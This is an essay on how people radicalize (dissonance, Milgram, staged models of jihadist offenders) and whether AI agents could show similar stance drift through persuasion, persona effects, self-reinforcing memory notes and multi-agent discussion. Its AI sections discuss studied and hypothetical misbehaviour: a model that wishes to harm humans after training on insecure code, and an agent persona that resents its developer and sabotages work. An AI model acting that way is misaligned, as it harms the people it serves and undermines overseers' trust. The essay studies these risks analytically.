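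Suppose Lena, who thinks of herself as a decent person, breaks a laboratory's window for an animal-rights group. She can ease her discomfort by deciding that the laboratory deserved it. That opinion removes one of her reasons for refusing to help with an arson attack, and refusing would make her question whether breaking the window was wrong too. In the psychologist Daryl Bem's account, opinion also follows action, but no discomfort is needed because people work out their attitudes by observing what they do.

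In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether doing a small favour makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Agreement was 22% among women they had never called before and 53% among those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. In a second experiment, they asked people to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn. Agreement was 17% among people they had not approached before and 76% among those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier. Even signing an unrelated petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to 47%, so the first favour may have changed how people saw themselves in general.

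This "foot-in-the-door" effect is smaller than those figures imply. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in 1983 and judged the effect weak at best, since nearly half of the studies found nothing or a shift in the wrong direction. A 2024 experiment by David Vaidis and colleagues, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, also cast doubt on dissonance theory. Participants who wrote an essay against their own view moved toward the essay's position, but those who felt free to refuse moved no further than those who had little choice. The theory predicts a difference, because someone who had no choice has nothing to justify. So acting against one's views can change them, but self-justification may not be the reason.

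Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the most famous example of gradual commitment to harm. An experimenter told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. The small increments may have made it easier to continue, because anyone who had just given 150 volts would have needed a reason why 165 was wrong.

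But Milgram did not compare this procedure with one that started at a high voltage, so his experiments cannot show how much the increments contributed. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb made that comparison in a similar experiment in 2016 and found little difference in obedience. Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight of Milgram's versions found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out. They reacted to a change in the situation, which a series of equal steps would not have included. Gina Perry and colleagues later found in Milgram's archive that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop.

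In 2007, Andy Martens and colleagues came closer to studying lethal violence by asking students to drop live bugs into what looked like a grinder, although a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Some students had to kill more bugs than others in a practice round, and then everyone killed as many as they liked within a time limit. Students who had killed more in practice went on to kill more, but only if they saw some similarity between themselves and bugs. Those who saw none had less to justify. In a third experiment, among students who had to kill more at first, those who then killed more also felt better. Students might have killed more because practice made them faster, but a 2010 follow-up by Martens and colleagues found an effect of initial killing beyond that of practice. The pattern supports self-justification, but killing bugs on a researcher's instructions is legal and few people condemn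 it.

The psychologist Ervin Staub applied a similar idea to whole societies. *The Roots of Evil* (1989) compares the Holocaust, the Armenian genocide, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the disappearances in Argentina. Staub describes a "continuum of destruction", in which a society in hardship blames a minority and begins to mistreat it. People want to believe that the victims deserve their treatment, so they think even less of them and come to accept worse treatment. Bystanders who do nothing also distance themselves from the victims. In Germany, the Nazis boycotted Jewish shops and dismissed Jewish civil servants in 1933, stripped Jews of citizenship in 1935, carried out a pogrom in 1938 and began mass murder in 1941.

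Staub chose cases that ended in mass killing, but South Africa and the American South discriminated by law for generations without reaching genocide. Earlier persecution may have made genocide possible in Germany, but leaders still had to decide on it, and self-justification among ordinary citizens does not explain why they did so during a war.

### Slow persuasion

In these accounts, people change because of something they do. Another common idea is that they gradually absorb extreme views from repeated messages. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested gradual exposure with 3,160 people, though on an ordinary economic policy. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of the policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and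 one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The effect of covert persuasion may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, but the 16 / d² rule of thumb gives about 13,800 per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.034. Asking people their views beforehand makes a study more precise than the rule assumes, but probably not enough to close that gap. The experiment is still good evidence against a large effect from covert persuasion.

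The result has limited implications for radicalization. People may seldom have raised the policy, so there may have been few covert arguments. The open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade. Nobody in the covert group took a public position, did a favour or gained a friend by changing their mind, and extremist groups ask for all of these. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that slow exposure alone changes people's views much, but it does not test gradual commitment. It also does not test whether an AI agent's own views change gradually as it rereads its notes.

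### The order of events in offenders' lives

Testing whether the steps come in a fixed order requires dated biographies. *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, 2016) reports the first test of the four-stage model by Silber and Bhatt of the New York Police Department. A team at Brandeis University reconstructed the lives of 135 Americans who had committed jihadist offences after radicalizing in the United States, using court papers, online posts, press profiles and family interviews. They recorded when each of 24 kinds of behaviour first became visible to others and checked whether it appeared at the stage the model predicted.

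| Behaviour | Predicted stage | Offenders who showed it | Share of them who showed it when predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a new religious authority | Before radicalization | 77 | 74% |
| Personal crisis | Before radicalization | 37 | 76% |
| Change of dress or lifestyle | 1 | 73 | 79% |
| Dropping out of school | 1 | 43 | 49% |
| Joining a circle of extremists | 2 | 93 | 97% |
| Voicing a desire to act | 2 | 115 | 97% |
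| Preparing for violence | 3 | 87 | 100% |

Klausen concluded that most offenders showed signs of passing through all the stages in a fairly predictable way, although no single behaviour appeared in every biography. Fourteen of the behaviours tended to occur where the model placed them. Leaving school or losing interest in work was common but could happen at any point.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many people would fit a whole sequence. Take someone who sought a new authority, changed their lifestyle, joined a circle and prepared for violence. If the chance of each behaviour coming at the right time were independent of the others, the chance that all four did would be:

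0.74 × 0.79 × 0.97 × 1.00 ≈ 0.57

So a little over half of such people would follow the predicted order, compared with only 1 in 6 if preparation always came last and the other three behaviours came in random order.

The method itself produces some of this order. Klausen's timelines ended with an arrest, a death or a journey to join a foreign group, so preparation for violence was bound to come near the end. Joining a circle nearly always came before voicing a desire to act, but a person without extremist friends has hardly anyone to tell, and nobody who could later describe it in court. Prosecutors also present their evidence as a sequence of steps leading to a crime.

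The case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway, shows that the steps can happen in a different order. In 2006 a friend gave him recordings of radical preachers, and by that November he and two friends were spending much of their time listening to such lectures. He grew a beard and adopted traditional clothing around January 2008. In April the three decided to fight abroad, and in August they flew to Pakistan, where al-Qaeda sent them home to attack there instead. Police arrested Zazi in September 2009. He had found his circle of friends more than a year before he changed his lifestyle, the reverse of the model's order.

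Zazi took about three years. In Klausen's study, the median time from the first sign of interest in jihadist ideas to the end point was 50 months, or 38 months without the slowest tenth. A quarter of the offenders took more than seven years. Elton Simpson, who attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Texas in 2015, had considered violence for nearly a decade. Close friends or relatives had drawn in everyone who radicalized within four to six months.

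Klausen also found that radicalization had sped up, from a median of 64 months for offenders who started before 2010 to about 19 months for those who started later. Klausen attributes this partly to social media and partly to the Islamic State's readiness to accept any volunteer. However, the study appeared in August 2016, so it could include someone who took seven years after starting in 2002 but not after starting in 2012. The later group would therefore look faster even if the pace had never changed. Klausen's explanation and this artefact may both contribute to the difference, and these figures cannot separate their effects.

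A later paper used the same 135 biographies. *Radicalization Trajectories* again started from the police model but looked for pairs of behaviours in which one often followed the other. Klausen, Libretti and colleagues (2018) concluded that offenders follow a limited number of highly scripted pathways, though only a handful of sequences anticipated terrorist crime. Of those who had joined a circle of extremists, 27.8% then voiced a desire to act. Of those who voiced one, 24.2% then took steps toward violence, and 53.5% of those who took such steps went on to a criminal act that no preventive arrest stopped. The shares apparently count only the next recorded behaviour, since most of the 135 offenders voiced a desire to act at some point. If each behaviour depended only on the one before it, the chance of going straight through from the circle to the crime would be:

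0.278 × 0.242 × 0.535 ≈ 0.036

That is about 1 person in 28. Most offenders did other things in between or did these things in a different order, so "scripted" describes the links between steps better than the whole process.

*Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (Jayasumana and Klausen, 2021) extended the data to 299 American and British jihadists. The median time to action was now 24 months, and a few people who took very long raised the mean to 34. Those who only went abroad to fight took a median of 14.5 months, while those who also plotted violence at home took 39.5, partly because the police had not caught them earlier. How long radicalization takes therefore depends on opportunity and policing as well as psychology.

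Jayasumana and Klausen also drew a typical path by working backward from the end point, at each step finding the behaviour that most often came just before the last one they had found. Each link may come from different people, so nobody may have followed the whole path. Jayasumana and Klausen also chose their cases for the amount of documentation available, which favours people whom prosecutors had investigated thoroughly.

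They then applied the method to 21 violent "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and belong to an online movement hostile to women. They found no typical pathway. A sample this small could easily have missed one, but there is also a reason to expect none. Klausen argues that jihadists behave predictably because their belief system prescribes how to dress, whom to avoid and where to fight. The incels had no comparable programme, and none is known to have met another in person. If this explanation is right, the order of steps comes from a particular ideology and its recruiters, so a single staircase would not describe extremists in general.

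Michael Jensen, Anita Atwell Seate and Patrick James looked for combinations of conditions associated with violence, without assuming the conditions occurred in any order. Among 56 violent and non-violent American extremists, they found eight combinations that led to violence. All eight included a sense that the person's community was a victim and a fundamental shift in how the person interpreted the world. This supports the claim that many paths lead to violence, although 56 people is a small sample for identifying eight paths.

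Change is therefore usually gradual, but the evidence for a fixed order is weak outside the last stages of jihadist plots. Hafez and Mullins reject an orderly sequence, but they report general agreement that people rarely go straight from inaction to violence without some ideology and a series of commitments to the cause.

### Radical opinion and violent action

Far more people approve of political violence than commit it. In older polls cited by McCauley and Moskalenko, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That was about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had acted. These figures fit their estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

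This comparison shows that approval is a poor predictor of who will attack, but it doesn't show whether approval matters. Suppose that 50,000 of 1 million adults approve and 500 of the million are offenders. If 400 of the offenders approved, 0.8% of those who approved offended, compared with about 0.01% of everyone else, a 76-fold difference. If only 25 of the offenders approved, both rates were 0.05% and approval made no difference. In both cases, more than 99% of those who approved did not offend. To tell which case is closer to the truth, researchers would need to know how many offenders held the opinion before they got involved. They can't learn this from Klausen's data because the study selected people who had acted for a jihadist cause.

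McCauley and Moskalenko support the separation of opinion from action with a 1969 review by the psychologist Allan Wicker, which found that attitudes are usually unrelated or only slightly related to what people do. In 1995 Stephen Kraus found a stronger link, with an average correlation of 0.38 across 88 studies that measured attitudes before behaviour. Attitudes predict behaviour best when the question matches the act, so asking people whether they would join a particular march predicts attendance better than asking what they think of protest. Polls on whether violence is "sometimes justified" are a poor match for an act like planting a bomb, and they don't measure whether the respondent has a weapon or knows anyone who would help.

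One of the few comparisons of terrorists with non-violent radicals found that the terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam. Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King (2010) profiled 58 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Europe and Canada, and 28 radicals who supported aims such as a caliphate but had not used violence. Both groups had felt excluded from society and distrusted the government. The terrorists were less likely to have taken part in political protest and more likely to have moved among people who admired violence and treated it as a source of status. But the comparison group was small. The researchers also interviewed most of the radicals but relied on court and press records for the terrorists, which may make the terrorists' ideas look simpler than they were.

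Opportunity can also determine whether someone acts on a radical opinion. Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, praised jihad online for months but did nothing violent. Then Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan as an agent, unintentionally giving him the means to act on his beliefs, and in 2009 he blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan.

Other people act before they adopt the beliefs. Horgan cites David Kilcullen, a counterinsurgency adviser, on "accidental guerrillas", who take up arms because foreign troops have arrived in their district and may care little about the global cause of the militants beside them. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists and found that nearly half had not opposed abortion when they first became involved. Many had gone to an event because a friend or fellow churchgoer invited them, and formed their convictions there.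 These activists mostly acted within the law, but their route resembles that of Sageman's jihadists who joined through friends and adopted the ideology later.

Such accounts come from memory, and converts to a cause may exaggerate how much they have changed. Self-justification also makes interviews with offenders after arrest hard to interpret. If people adopt beliefs that excuse what they have done, someone who bombed out of loyalty to a brother may sincerely describe a religious duty, just as someone who really did start with that duty would. Letters, posts or messages from before the person became involved could distinguish the two. In Klausen's study, 75 of the 135 offenders had visibly sought out jihadist material, and 63 of them did so in the first phase, as the model predicts. That is evidence of early interest, but people can read about a cause without believing in it.

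Horgan, who wanted researchers to pay less attention to extremist belief, acknowledges that it often precedes violence. In a 2018 article, Bart Schuurman and Max Taylor accept much of the criticism of radicalization as a concept but argue that dropping belief altogether goes too far. They propose studying fanaticism, a commitment so consuming that it governs how a person sees everything else. Whether fanaticism leads to violence depends partly on what the ideology requires of its followers. Their focus on fanaticism fits the finding that obsessive passion for a cause is among the strongest correlates of radical intentions.

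Schuurman studied the Hofstad group, a loose circle of a few dozen young Dutch Islamists. Several of them thought it right to kill people who insulted Islam. In 2004 one member, Mohammed Bouyeri, murdered the film-maker Theo van Gogh, who had made a film criticizing the treatment of women in Islam. Bouyeri's choice of victim is hard to understand without his beliefs. But others in the group shared those beliefs and did not kill anyone, so the beliefs alone do not explain why he did.

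## Can an AI agent be radicalized? Three views and what each mechanism requires

Researchers agree that Bouyeri had beliefs, even if they dispute how much those beliefs explain, but there is no such agreement about AI agents. Anyone can still observe stance drift, a lasting change in the views an agent states or acts on without a change to its instructions. Drift toward extreme views would correspond to radicalization of opinion, and drift toward extreme acts to radicalization of action. Writers on AI disagree about whether either would count as radicalization.

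### A stance that shifts, lasts and guides action

Some, including Hall and Nguyen, hold that what lies beneath an agent's stance makes no practical difference. If an agent that screens job applications becomes hostile to some kind of applicant, those people lose the job whether or not the agent feels anything about them. Hall and Nguyen expect agents to decide insurance claims, shortlist applicants and arbitrate commercial disputes, so the views agents express could matter a great deal even if they are not "genuine".

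In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a system as having a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour makes sense as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really believes it. He also argues that people who chat with a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation and memory. If so, that entity could radicalize while the model went on serving other users as before.

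Even a simple program can have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Radicalization needs a stricter test, in which the stance must outlast the conversation and affect choices in new situations, and ELIZA meets neither condition.

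There is some evidence that a model's stated views and its choices shift together. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics before and after an activity. Some models debated another model or faced its attempts to persuade them for ten rounds, while others read long texts or did research on the web. The team also set tasks in which each available action implied a position. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's position changed.

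| Model and activity | Stated view changed | Choice of action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reading | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

In debates, GPT-5's stated views changed more often than its choices of action, while Claude showed the reverse pattern, so a questionnaire alone could overstate or understate changes in behavior. Models sometimes answer the same question differently by chance, but GPT-5's shift of only 1.7% after web research suggests that chance explains little of its larger shifts. These tests measure whether views shift and whether they guide action, but not whether the changes last, because the arguments were still in the context window during the second round of questions.

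### A character that the context calls for

On a second view, the agent is playing a persona, a character that a language model takes on when instructed or when the context suggests it. Hall and Nguyen suggest that an agent doing grinding work adopts the persona of the kind of person who does such work. Alex Imas, who ran the overwork experiment with them, told *Wired* that the change was closer to role-playing.

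Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, develop this idea at length in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model first learns to predict text. To predict what people will write next, it has to represent what they want and believe, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and this training selects one character and refines it. On this account, someone who uses an AI assistant is dealing mainly with that character, much as a reader deals with a character in a novel rather than with its author.

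On this account, training a model on one kind of act makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would do it, which changes its behavior in other ways too. Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security holes into computer code, and it then expressed a wish to harm humans. When researchers used the same examples but had the user ask for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear, which fits the account because writing bad code on request is not evidence of bad character.

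On this view, if the context implies that the Assistant has had to do menial work without its consent, the model may portray it as a mistreated worker who resents its developer or humanity. The portrayal could extend to sabotage. Marks and colleagues present this as an implication of their account, not as an observation. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. Training it to deny this status might backfire, because the model could infer that the Assistant is concealing what it thinks.

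Most of their evidence comes from training, which changes the model, whereas an agent with persistent memory only rereads text. But they also cite work in which text alone had an effect. Chen and colleagues found that the same internal representations of traits such as "evil" lie behind shifts caused by training and by prompts. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations could move a model away from its usual Assistant character.

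Like the need for significance, this account could be used to explain almost anything. Nearly any output fits some character, and when a model does what no person would do, such as contradicting itself on whether 3 + 5 = 8, Marks and colleagues say it is playing the character badly. They also say they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's sentence announcing the result of a coin toss. Heads meant a dice problem, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though the sentence was the user's. In such tests, the model as it was before Assistant training usually gave the two about equal odds.

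The coin toss matters here because a preference that shows up outside a character's own lines might persist after the context that called for it is gone, while a stance that belongs only to the character should disappear with that context.

### Without needs or anything to lose

Others think that radicalization is the wrong word. Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist at the Indian Statistical Institute, argues in The Wire that language models have no fatigue, suffering or political agency, and that they reproduce patterns in what people have written. Maitra adds that extensive training on management literature and free-market economics might equally produce praise of productivity and deregulation.

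The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in *Robot says* that computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires. In the British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden gives this as one reason why robots will not take over. The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) likewise argues in *AI and the false consciousness trap* that what AI bots do has causes but no intent behind it. Varoufakis mainly worries that people who believe a bot is conscious will more willingly accept the influence of the company that owns it.

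A reader commenting on Hall and Nguyen's post argued that material interests, a body and economic dependency sustain class consciousness in people, and that agents have none of these. A miner on strike needs the wages, lives among other miners and would lose friends by crossing the picket line. These pressures keep the miner from dropping the view on days when the arguments for it seem weak. An agent loses nothing by dropping a view, so it should stop making radical statements once the text that prompted them is gone.

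That is a good reason to expect shallow stances, but persistent memory can keep the text in place. The same commenter thought the notes agents pass on without human review were a real problem, whatever one calls the attitudes in them. In Kruglanski's theory, a person's other needs normally restrain extremism. If an agent has no needs, its restraints have to come from training, instructions and supervision.

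### What each mechanism would need

The accounts of human radicalization differ in how much they demand of a mind. Some need only a certain kind of text.

| Mechanism in people | What it requires | What could supply it in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | A pool of arguments that leans one way | Documents, search results and messages |
| Social comparison | Sensitivity to others' positions | Views that users or other agents state |
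| Grievance | A record of treatment, read as unfair | Notes about rejected work or ignored requests |
| Slippery slope | Past acts that shape self-description | Logs of its actions and a profile it can edit |
| Echo chamber | A filter on what it reads, and distrust of outsiders | Search over its own notes, and warnings in them |
| Significance quest | A need to matter | At most, a persona that has one |
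| Conflict between groups | A rival group | Team labels, or a story of humans against AIs |

Agents meet the first requirement whenever they read something one-sided. Geng and colleagues had models read political works of up to 80,000 words. With conservative works, longer reading generally produced larger shifts, while with progressive works the shifts usually came early or not at all. Stated views moved less when the models did their own research than when they read assigned texts (10.8% versus 27.2% for Grok 4). Research may have exposed the models to a wider range of arguments, or to less text.

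Separating the influence of others' positions from the influence of their reasons is as hard in models as it was in Burnstein and Vinokur's students. Geng and colleagues compared several styles of persuasion, including one that relied on information and one that relied on what prominent people think. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases with information and in 64.4% with prominent people's views, which suggests that positions matter a lot. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 27.2% and 15.1%. But each conversation ran for ten rounds, so even those that relied on prominent people's views were bound to include some reasons.

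A grievance requires an event to be interpreted as unfair, not just recorded. The log entry "Summary rejected, fifth revision" could be interpreted that way because of a later message, the agent's own note or the model's general idea of how workers react. Relative deprivation also requires a comparison, so the agent would have to learn what others received.

Whether the slippery slope could occur in an AI agent depends partly on which explanation of the human effect is right. Festinger's requires discomfort, which Maitra and Boden would deny that any machine can feel. Bem's requires only that people infer their attitudes from what they have done, and Marks and colleagues describe something very similar when they treat an act as evidence of character. If their account applies to an agent's notes as well as its training, the note "I deleted the records" should change the agent more than the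 note "the user told me to delete the records".

An agent that searches its notes for whatever resembles its current situation is filtering what it sees. When it deals with a difficult manager, for example, it finds its earlier notes about difficult managers. This creates an epistemic bubble in Nguyen's sense. An echo chamber also requires distrust, which a single stored sentence could create, such as "Reviewers' corrections are arbitrary and not worth reading."

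The need to matter is the hardest requirement to meet. A model can play an ambitious character, but there is no evidence that a scripted ambition would dominate its behaviour the way a strong need can dominate a person's. A rival group is easier to supply. In Turner's self-categorization theory, members need only a sense of who belongs and where outsiders stand, which a prompt could provide.

### The memory loop

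Persistent memory turns these one-off influences into a cycle. An agent acts, writes a note about the result, and retrieves the note in a later session before acting again. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this cycle can lock in a mistake. An agent calls an online service several times, gets no reply because the service is briefly overloaded, and records that the service has failed. It avoids the service in later sessions, so it never sees the service working and never corrects the note. The paper calls this self-reinforcing error.

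A complaint could work the same way. Suppose an agent accurately records that its manager rejects work without giving reasons. In the next session it doesn't ask for reasons, so it receives none, and it accurately records another unexplained rejection.

Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that people change more slowly because they meet resistance from the world around them, whereas an agent may increasingly learn from feedback that it selected itself. If the agent can also edit a description of its own character that loads into every session, the description acts more as a set of governing rules than as an aspiration, because the edit takes effect at once.

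A simple model shows how much the loop can add. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Let 0 be a neutral stance and 1 the extreme end of the scale. In each session the agent's circumstances push it by an amount b, and its notes carry over a share w of the stance it had before:

next stance = b + w × stored stance

The stance stops changing when the next value equals the stored one, so s = b + w × s. When w is below 1, this gives s = b / (1 − w). With b = 0.1, an agent without memory stays at 0.1. The table shows what happens to agents that start from neutral.

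| Session | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 | w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Settles at | 0.2 | 1.0 | End of scale | End of scale |

The push is equally mild in every column. Memory doubles its effect at w = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at w = 0.9. At w = 1 or more, the stance keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. The loop would amplify a push toward moderation just as much.

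The value of w also determines how long a stance lasts once the push ends. The stance halves every session at w = 0.5, takes about seven sessions to halve at w = 0.9, and never fades at w = 1. An agent that gives its notes little weight would behave as Maitra and Boden expect, while one that gives them a lot would look much more like a person with a settled conviction.

Tallam's small experiment gives a rough idea of w, though for a style of decision-making and not a political view. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and small model, began with a self-description that stressed caution. Tallam replaced it with one that stressed quick, confident action, let the agent collect memories from users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description. Another model scored its answers to five risky business decisions for how strongly they showed the hasty style. The score was 2.0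 at the start, 7.0 under the new description and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

If that share were w, the effect of a constant push would level off at about three times the size of the push (1 / 0.32 ≈ 3.1). But the score under the new description was 7.0 with or without the memories, so the two influences did not add together as the model assumes. The agent may also have correctly remembered that its users wanted quick answers.

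Several features of a memory system would raise w. Notes that load into every session weigh more than notes the agent has to search for. A note that states one conclusion without expressing any doubt gives the agent nothing to test. An agent that chooses what to store can write ten notes about one bad afternoon and later count them as ten separate pieces of evidence, the same mistake the jurors made when they had all noticed the same detail.

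Liao and colleagues tried to lower it by storing several possible explanations, each with a probability, so that the agent would still see "the service was briefly overloaded" beside "the service has failed". An observation that supports a rival explanation cuts the favoured one's probability to 0.25. Their system had the best average score on tests of long conversations and simulated household tasks, but these don't test political views. It also gives older notes a lower priority in searches, but a note's age resets whenever new evidence updates it, so a complaint that comes up every day never loses priority. The system also treats each supporting observation as independent, so three pieces of evidence of strength 0.5 raise an explanation's probability from 0.5 to 0.94 even if all three describe the same event.

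Researchers could estimate w directly for a given model and memory system. They would start fresh copies of the agent with notes ranging from mild to extreme, then measure how much more extreme the answers become as the notes become more extreme. They would also have to score the notes that the agents write afterwards, because a stance that isn't recorded in the notes can't carry over through them.

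## What happens when AI agents talk to one another

Besides reading its own notes, an AI agent may work with other agents, answer their messages or read what they post. If group polarization and echo chambers depend only on which messages reach whom, groups of agents should show both. But if they depend on human motives, such as the wish to hold a valued opinion a little more strongly than other people do, agents might talk at length without becoming more extreme.

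### Repeating the French experiment

Liu and colleagues repeated Moscovici and Zavalloni's 1969 experiment with AI agents in place of French students. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the same scale from −3 to +3, so the group leaned positive, with an average of 1.5. They discussed a question until they agreed and then rated it again individually. If agents polarize as people do, the average should rise above 1.5.

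The agents' average rating fell slightly, by a mean of 0.09 points across 24 runs with three models. The runs varied widely (standard deviation 0.56), so the standard error is 0.56 / √24 ≈ 0.11 and the true shift probably lies between −0.33 and +0.15. By contrast, the French students moved 0.28 points further in favour of de Gaulle and 0.48 points further against Americans. In 21 of the 24 runs, the agents' final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests that they compromised. In trial runs with the same starting ratings, groups had moved 0.58 points toward the centre. The size of the drift is uncertain, but neither set of runs showed polarization.

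Liu and colleagues then added one of five sentences to every agent's description to test whether a particular motive would produce the human effect. According to the theories behind them, four of the sentences should have made the groups more extreme, but none did so reliably. A sentence about being open to new arguments raised the shift by 0.19 points, but the true effect could be zero. A sentence about preferring to say what one thinks raised the number of speaking turns per run from 2.5 to 6.2, but the ratings stayed near the middle. Only the fifth sentence, about not wanting to hold the group up, had a reliable effect, lowering the average by another 0.23 points, as predicted.

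These results are not conclusive. The ordinary groups hardly had a discussion, with 2.5 speaking turns among four agents. The agent that started at 3 was already at the end of the scale, so it could not move further in that direction. The wording of the agents' descriptions also affected the results, and one version produced a shift of −0.44. All three models were small or fast versions, and larger models might behave differently.

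Each group also ran on a single model. Copies of one model share most of their evidence, like the jurors who had all noticed the same detail, so they may have few new arguments for one another. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that small groups of models that deliberated gave more accurate estimates than a larger number of independent answers did, but it treats groups of three copies of one model as a boundary case. Repeating the French experiment with a different model behind each agent would test whether a shortage of new arguments explains the missing shift.

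### Six models discuss electric cars

Liu and colleagues' agents all started on one side or at neutral, so the experiment tested group polarization. A separate question is whether agents that start on opposite sides converge or divide into camps. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten agents discussed government subsidies for electric cars. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and a starting opinion between −1 and +1. In each of 20 rounds, the agents wrote statements and then answered six questions. Three were worded in favour of subsidies and three against, so an agent that agreed with all six would score 0.

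The researchers measured division as the standard deviation of the ten opinions, which was 0.47 at the start. They tried four arrangements with each of six models. In the first, every agent read every statement. In the second, each agent named the others it took seriously and read only their statements. In the third, group labels matched the agents' starting opinions, and agents gave more weight to their own group. In the fourth, agents answered the questions again each round without discussion, with their own earlier answers in view. The table shows the final standard deviation. Four figures in the last column come from adding or subtracting differences the researchers report.

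| Model | Everyone reads everyone | Agents choose whom to read | Group labels | No discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

When every agent read every statement, all six populations ended closer together than they began. Only GPT-4.1 agents with group labels ended further apart, as Turner's self-categorization theory would predict. But GPT-4.1 agents moved just as far apart without discussion, so the labels seem only to have cancelled the moderating effect of discussion. The labels had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 5 agents, which stayed as divided as they began when they discussed with labels but moved closer together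 without discussion.

When all the agents began at 0 with personas that took no side, they did not divide under any of the models, and the standard deviation was only about 0.03 after 30 rounds. Letting these agents choose whom to read made no difference, because there were no camps to choose between. On a second topic, the four-day working week, the models ranked in much the same order from most to least divided. However, both topics are economic policy, and each result comes from three to five runs.

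The researchers also tested five of the models with firmer personas, five agents strongly for subsidies and five strongly against. Vinokur and Burnstein had found that discussion narrowed the gap in groups of students that were also evenly split. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side. With discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash kept two separate camps, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents ended on their original side. Among the GPT-4.1 agents, supporters of subsidies moved from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. Discussion probably did not cause that movement, although it resembles group polarization, because the whole GPT-4.1 population was more spread out without discussion (0.85) than with it (0.75). Without such a comparison, researchers could mistake a model's own drift for the influence of its peers.

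Other work also suggests that agents tend to agree. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues in which networks of agents drifted toward consensus unless the researchers gave them confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits existing views. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports that Erica Cau and colleagues attributed convergence to agents accepting views more readily than they reject them, rather than to flattery. Models also exaggerate agreement when they replay human discussions, according to *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026).

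### How a population of agents divides

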